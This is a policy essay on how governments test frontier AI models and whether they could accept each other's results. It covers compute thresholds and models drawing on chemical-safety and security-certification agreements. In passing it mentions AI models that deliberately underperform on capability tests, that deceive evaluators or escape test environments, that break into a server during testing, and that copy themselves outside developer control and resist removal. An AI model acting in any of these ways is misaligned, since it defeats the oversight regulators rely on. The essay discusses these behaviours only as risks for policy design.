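Britain has no general law that requires developers to test frontier models. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it carries no penalties. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, but the ministry could still receive risk assessments that a foreign government would want to see.

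### One model in Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to offer a chatbot based on it in Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai. In Paris, all the EU's duties for models with systemic risk apply. In San Francisco, SB 53 requires no report on the model, however dangerous it is, because it is below the law's compute threshold. In Shanghai, the company needs a security assessment because the public will use the chatbot, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

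If the company had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, all three sets of rules would apply, and it might look for one test that satisfied them all. A test on a simulated network would give EU regulators evidence about cyberattack risk and help California's officials judge whether the company had followed its framework. It would also interest US federal officials, although the NSA has its own benchmark. But it wouldn't count towards the Chinese assessment, which measures the content of answers.

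A test of the chatbot's safeguards comes closest to meeting the requirements of the EU, California and China. Testers could ask it for help with terrorism and other violence, in English, French and Chinese, and keep every answer. If 60 of 2,000 answers were harmful, the model would have answered acceptably 97 percent of the time, above China's 90 percent requirement for this kind of content. Under the EU's rules, the 60 failures would matter more than the percentage. If even one gave a workable method for obtaining a dangerous pathogen, the company would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. California would judge the result against the commitments in the company's own framework.

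The three authorities could therefore share the questions and transcripts, but not the score or the verdict. The shared questions would cover only a small part of each assessment. The company would still need hundreds of questions about Chinese politics that no American or European authority asks for, and some of the answers that China requires could count against the model elsewhere. The EU would want evidence about large-scale manipulation and fundamental rights, which SB 53 doesn't cover. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally, while China's rules don't cover internal use.

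Rules for reporting incidents would also differ. Suppose that during a test one of the company's agents breaks into a small firm's server, and nobody is hurt. The EU's Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the company probably wouldn't have to report the break-in there. The Code's other deadlines run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

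The possible penalties also differ greatly. Three percent of the company's turnover would be $60 million, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. In China, the company could lose permission to operate the service, which might cost it more than either fine.

### What a compute threshold misses

Legislators chose compute for good reasons. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it was the most suitable way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. It is measurable, it correlates with capability and risk, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when capabilities can't yet be tested. They regarded a threshold as a first filter, not a measure of how dangerous a model is.

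In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that even the filter misses important models. Its *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A post quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) confirms that the figures include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. California also counts that later training, so a different way of counting doesn't explain the low figures. A commenter there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

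Some 2026 Claude models near the frontier are therefore probably covered by EU law but not by California law. Outsiders had no reliable way to know this, because developers usually keep their compute secret. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but Anthropic says that outsiders have generally overestimated its compute. A foreign authority may thus be unable to tell whether a model is subject to another country's law.

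The three models above the threshold weren't the most capable of their time either. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares several models on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and OpenAI's o3 scored 149, yet o3 isn't on the list of models above 10²⁶ operations. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without a matching increase in initial training. Kaplan was arguing against a limit on how well a model predicts text after its initial training, but the comparison is also evidence against a compute threshold.

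Better training methods will widen the gap. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A dangerous ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations would then need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, more developers will be able to afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed compute threshold could therefore cover many models that are well behind the frontier and still miss an efficient model at the frontier.

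When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the law's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. McCandlish also argues that relying on the higher threshold alone left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A lower threshold would have brought more models under SB 53, but the law's narrow definition of an incident might still have excluded a break-in that injured nobody.

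Governments could instead decide which models to cover by testing what they can do. Anthropic (2026) proposed this in June, with revenue and spending thresholds to catch very large developers, and the American order already does it for hacking. But someone then has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. A careless evaluation, or a model that deliberately underperforms, could free a developer from every other duty.

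A low compute threshold could trigger a short set of capability tests, and the results could decide which models need a full assessment. Among the binding regimes, the EU's comes closest to this, because the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Other governments could easily copy the arrangement, but they would have to choose the tests. If each used a classified benchmark like the NSA's, a developer might not know which countries' rules applied, even if it knew exactly how much compute it had used.

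## Whether governments could accept each other's results

Governments can accept each other's test results even when their rules differ. They have done so for chemicals since 1981 and have similar arrangements for laboratories and computer security products. These arrangements work partly because governments limit what they promise to accept and check one another's work.

### Chemicals, laboratories and computer security

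The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires each member to accept another member's safety study of a chemical if the laboratory used OECD test methods and followed OECD principles of good laboratory practice. Suppose a French laboratory finds that a new pesticide harms rats above a certain dose. Japan has to accept the study, but it can still ban the pesticide or allow less of it in food than France does. Each government also decides which studies a company has to submit.

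The OECD has more than 160 agreed test methods. Its principles of good laboratory practice cover how a laboratory plans, runs, records and archives a study. One study director is responsible for the whole study, and quality assurance staff who don't work on it check that it follows the principles. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

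A second OECD decision added compulsory checks in 1989, according to a Government of Canada guide. Countries must inspect laboratories and audit individual studies, and members have to accept another country's data only if that country has an authority that does this. Non-members can also join, and seven had joined fully, including India and Brazil, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

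The system does not cover trials of medicines in people. The 1981 decision contains no exception for national security. Governments have little need for one, because they can still ban any chemical and studies of rats rarely reveal military secrets.

Laboratory accreditation covers a much wider range of tests. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and national accreditors decide which laboratories meet it. Members of ILAC, an international association of accreditors, evaluated one another so that a buyer in Brazil could trust a test report from a laboratory that only the Korean accreditor had visited. Global Accreditation Cooperation, which replaced ILAC in January 2026, says the arrangement still relies on peer evaluation (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026).

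Accredited laboratories also have to show that they get the right answers. TTLABS (2024), the accreditor for Trinidad and Tobago, expects the laboratories it accredits to take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser typically sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. If no suitable test exists, a laboratory has to find another way to compare its results with those of other laboratories.

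The members of this arrangement are accreditors, so a government is bound by it only if it writes accreditation into its own rules, and it can later change those rules. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which oversees approval of phones and other radio equipment, voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by organisations that the US government considers a security risk.

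The Common Criteria arrangement, which covers products such as firewalls and smart cards, is the closest of the three to frontier AI testing because its evaluators look for weaknesses an attacker could use. A laboratory tests the product, a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate, and the other participants recognise it. Experts from other countries periodically observe each national body as it certifies a product. The arrangement had 33 participants in December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some, including Jordan and Belgium, recognise certificates but don't issue any.

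This arrangement also has the strictest limits, and governments are least willing to rely on each other's certificates where a hidden weakness would do the most damage. Under the version signed in 2014, participants generally have to recognise only certificates at the two lowest of seven levels of assurance, or certificates based on security requirements they wrote together. A country can also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

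### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

These arrangements depend on a stable method, competent laboratories, regular cross-checks and enough trust to make the checks believable.

Frontier AI doesn't have stable test methods. The OECD amends its collection of chemical tests almost every year, but it usually adds or revises only a few, and a good test for skin irritation can stay useful for decades. By contrast, two models solved AISI's Zero Energy network the first time the institute used it. AI models also change after testing in a way that chemicals don't, since a developer can alter a model's filters overnight. Governments that accepted each other's results would therefore need to give each result an expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate it.

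Governments could put the lasting parts of an agreement, such as rules for records and independent checks, in a binding text and let specialists replace the tests. In 2018, the OECD's governing council similarly authorised a technical committee to amend the list of test methods.

Another template is an agreement on fixed-time certification published by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. It covers a French and a German scheme that give evaluators a set time to examine a product. The participants promise to aim for a comparable level of assurance and to keep discussing their methods. A similar certificate for an AI model could state that a qualified team with a specified level of access failed to get past the biology filter in 20 working days. That statement would remain true as methods improved, but it would become less reassuring.

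Few competent laboratories exist, and accreditors would have trouble judging them. Accreditors usually approve a laboratory for particular tests. They could check whether it runs a question set correctly, keeps full logs and calculates uncertainty properly. They would find it much harder to certify that its staff are good at thinking of new attacks, which matters more when a test finds nothing. The best judges of that skill are other evaluators, who often compete for the same contracts or depend on the same developers.

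Cross-checks would be the easiest condition to meet. Laboratories in a proficiency test commonly get a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. A z above 3 or below −3 usually means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. On the arithmetic test in the network's 2024 pilot, the American score was 96.4 percent. If that is the accepted value and the tolerable spread is 2 percentage points, Singapore's first score of 89.9 percent gives a z of about −3.3. Its corrected score of 96.2 percent gives −0.1, and the British score of 94.8 percent gives −0.8. The check would have flagged the score affected by Singapore's software fault and passed the British result.

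But nobody knows the accepted value for a dangerous capability, and the average of several laboratories' results would be too low if they had all missed something. An organiser could avoid this problem by training an open-weight model to hide a harmless ability, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle, and checking which laboratories found it. The NAAIMES members could do this without asking any developer for access. If a laboratory failed to find the ability, the others would have good reason not to rely on its reassuring results.

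Trust is the hardest condition to meet. If governments copied the Common Criteria exception for classified information, it might exclude most of the tests that matter, since the US benchmark for hacking ability is classified and the most useful biology questions are too dangerous to publish. The exception also wouldn't help a government that worried about political pressure on a foreign institute. Good laboratory practice protects against pressure inside a laboratory by keeping quality assurance staff independent of the study, but it has no similar safeguard against a minister who wants a national company's model to look safe or a rival's to look dangerous. Inspectors from the same government may not help much, so an AI agreement would probably need foreign observers, as Common Criteria has.

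### The Paris Declaration

At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the broadest commitment so far.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press counts differ, and Japan's place on the list is disputed. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the country had decided not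 to sign, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They say the NAAIMES network can help make results more comparable.

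A standard format would help governments understand and compare findings, but no signatory promised to accept another country's finding in place of its own test. The wording does allow a government to go further. The signatories commit to follow safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so Canada, for example, could recognise a British standard.

Limiting the repository to non-sensitive findings is sensible, but it will make the repository least useful for extreme risks. A Finnish official might learn that a model had passed a biology test, but not see the questions or answers. The repository's managers would also have to leave out some question sets, or replace them often, to avoid contamination.

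CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the Declaration can't be enforced. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed. CeSIA's complaint is fair, because the text contains no penalties or deadlines. A company could sign, publish very little and claim that the rest was sensitive.

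The OECD system developed gradually, which gives some reason for patience. Members applied its methods provisionally before accepting a legal duty in 1981, and inspections became compulsory eight years later. But the Paris signatories have only declared an intention, and eight years would be far too long to wait for checks on AI tests.

Japan has a different objection. Kihara said that governments shouldn't commit to a particular approach at this stage. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. Japan's position is compatible with the OECD's version of mutual acceptance, in which every country interprets the data for itself. It would be harder to reconcile with a common framework for managing risk, which might eventually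 require Japan to respond to a result in a particular way.

### Britain's plans with Canada and the G20

Britain and Canada are trying a closer partnership. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, announces regular exchanges on evaluation methods and says the two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. They therefore plan to recognise how a company protects its models, but not yet the results of tests.

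Unlike the Paris repository, the partnership could still let Canadian officials read the details of a dangerous finding that AISI would never publish. The two governments will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If Canadian staff also worked at AISI for a few months, they could judge for themselves how well it tests models. But AISI may have to withhold what developers or the American government told it in confidence, and its own access to American models is uncertain.

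In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not sign in Paris, but both belong to the G20 and could join the Compact. To get both signatures, Britain may have to settle for general principles. The part on independent checks would help with mutual recognition if the members agreed on who counts as independent and what access a checker needs.

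### Chinese proposals and the American refusal

China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and says no country or company can find effective solutions alone, as Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported in September. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation whose expert groups include foreign researchers, has made more detailed proposals.

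The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposed a UN platform that would promote mutual recognition of technical standards and could gradually create binding duties through international conventions. The conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries begin by exchanging test methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It also recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, which would prevent a common misunderstanding between laboratories.

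The order of these steps is sensible and close to how the NAAIMES members have worked. Experts from Cambridge and the British Standards Institution contributed to the 2026 report alongside staff of Chinese companies. However, the report doesn't represent any country's position, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

CICIR, a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, made a more modest proposal after the American and Chinese presidents met in September. According to Newspim, a South Korean news agency, its researcher Liu Chong wants the two countries to begin with a common language for AI risk. They would agree on which autonomous actions count as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They wouldn't have to share key technology or model weights. Liu also wants American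 companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their models are closed, a demand that would place little burden on Chinese developers.

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the absence of global rules a huge risk, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026).

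Trump's position rules out a UN body with power over American companies, but not necessarily the use of foreign test results. The United States belongs to the OECD and to the Common Criteria arrangement, and in both it still makes the final decision about what its citizens may buy. An agreement on test data could be presented to Washington as a way to spare American companies from repeating the same test in ten countries.

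### Why several tests can be better than one

Even if every government were willing to accept another's results, relying on a single test would make it more likely that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. If each institute had a 30 percent chance of missing the ability, and three institutes tested the model independently, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If two of them instead accepted the first one's result, the chance would be 30 percent.

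Real tests aren't fully independent, because institutes use the same software and read the same papers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that makes every institute miss the ability, and that otherwise each misses it independently about 22 percent of the time. Each institute alone still has a 30 percent chance of missing it, but the chance that all three do is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³ ≈ 0.11

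or 11 percent. This is much better than 30 percent, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. A fourth institute with the same methods would hardly help, while one with different methods might help a great deal.

Independent tests also take up scarce evaluators and add to the risk of leaks and accidents. Mutual acceptance could free some evaluators for other work. If Canada accepts AISI's hacking results, for example, its institute can spend its time on fraud or on attacks in French. But a finance ministry might see the agreement as a reason to close the institute.

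Governments could reduce this problem by acting at once on another country's evidence that a model is dangerous, and using a finding of no danger only to help choose what to test next. This would save less money than the OECD system does, but a second team would still have a chance to find what the first one missed.

### Partial routes

Several arrangements would fall short of full mutual recognition. Each would require something different from the two leading AI powers.

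| Route | What the United States would need to do | What China would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept data but not verdicts | Let CAISSI and American developers share full test logs with foreign institutes | Share test records on weapons, hacking and loss of control separately from those on political content |
| Accredit evaluators | Give foreign evaluators access to unreleased models and accept their audits | Give independent evaluators a legal right of access during development |
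| Divide subjects among institutes | Promise to keep sharing results even during a dispute | Set up or name an institute that other governments trust to report bad news about Chinese models |
| Agree on a few red lines | Accept a limit on American developers and reveal enough evidence for others to check it | Turn parts of its voluntary risk framework into binding rules and let outsiders verify compliance |

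The most promising option is for governments to accept each other's test data but draw their own conclusions. If AISI gave officials in Brussels the complete records of an attack on a simulated network, they could apply their own scoring rule and decide whether the absence of defenders mattered. The main obstacle is that institutes often don't own the information, which a developer may have supplied in confidence. A full transcript of a successful attack may also be too dangerous to send. Governments could begin with open-weight models, which they can test without a developer's permission.

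Accreditation would suit the growing number of private evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois law and the White House Accord all create work for outside assessors, and one recognised qualification could save a company from hiring a different team for each. Accreditation would also make it harder for a developer to choose an evaluator that is incompetent or too friendly to it. But an accredited evaluator with poor access would still produce a poor test, and its accreditation could make the result look more reliable than it is. Any scheme should therefore require evaluators to report what the developer withheld.

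China is further from this arrangement than the United States, where evaluators at least have voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that China's rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, identifies the risk that models could deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Like the earlier versions, it is only guidance.

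Dividing the work by subject would save the most effort. Britain might lead on testing for hacking, the United States on chemical weapons and Singapore on failures in Asian languages. But everyone would then depend on the lead institute for each subject, and the request to keep new American models from AISI showed how quickly such an arrangement could break down. A second institute could repeat a random fifth of the lead institute's tests. If five of the lead institute's tests had serious faults, the second institute would have about a 67 percent chance of repeating at least one of them, though it would find the fault only if it didn't make the same mistake. Close allies could try this now. The United States and China wouldn't let each other lead on hacking, because an institute that tests for it also learns how to attack.

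Red lines appeal to governments that can't agree on much else. Liu doubts that anyone can draw clear ones while the technology changes so quickly, and prefers responses that adjust as risks change. Disputes over whether a model has crossed OpenAI's own thresholds support that view. A line based on an event would be clearer than one based on a capability. For example, governments could agree to act if an AI agent copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control and resists removal. People could still argue about what counts as resisting, but they wouldn't have to estimate how much the model might help a novice.

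In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for urgent AI incidents, which could be used to report such an event. They planned to discuss the details when Trump and Xi Jinping met in November. Each side would have reason to doubt the other's warnings, since a false alarm could slow a competitor. If the Americans sent a warning about a Chinese open-weight model, they could include the exact test settings, and the Chinese could repeat the test that day. For a closed American model, Chinese officials would have only the transcript and CAISSI's assurance that it was accurate.
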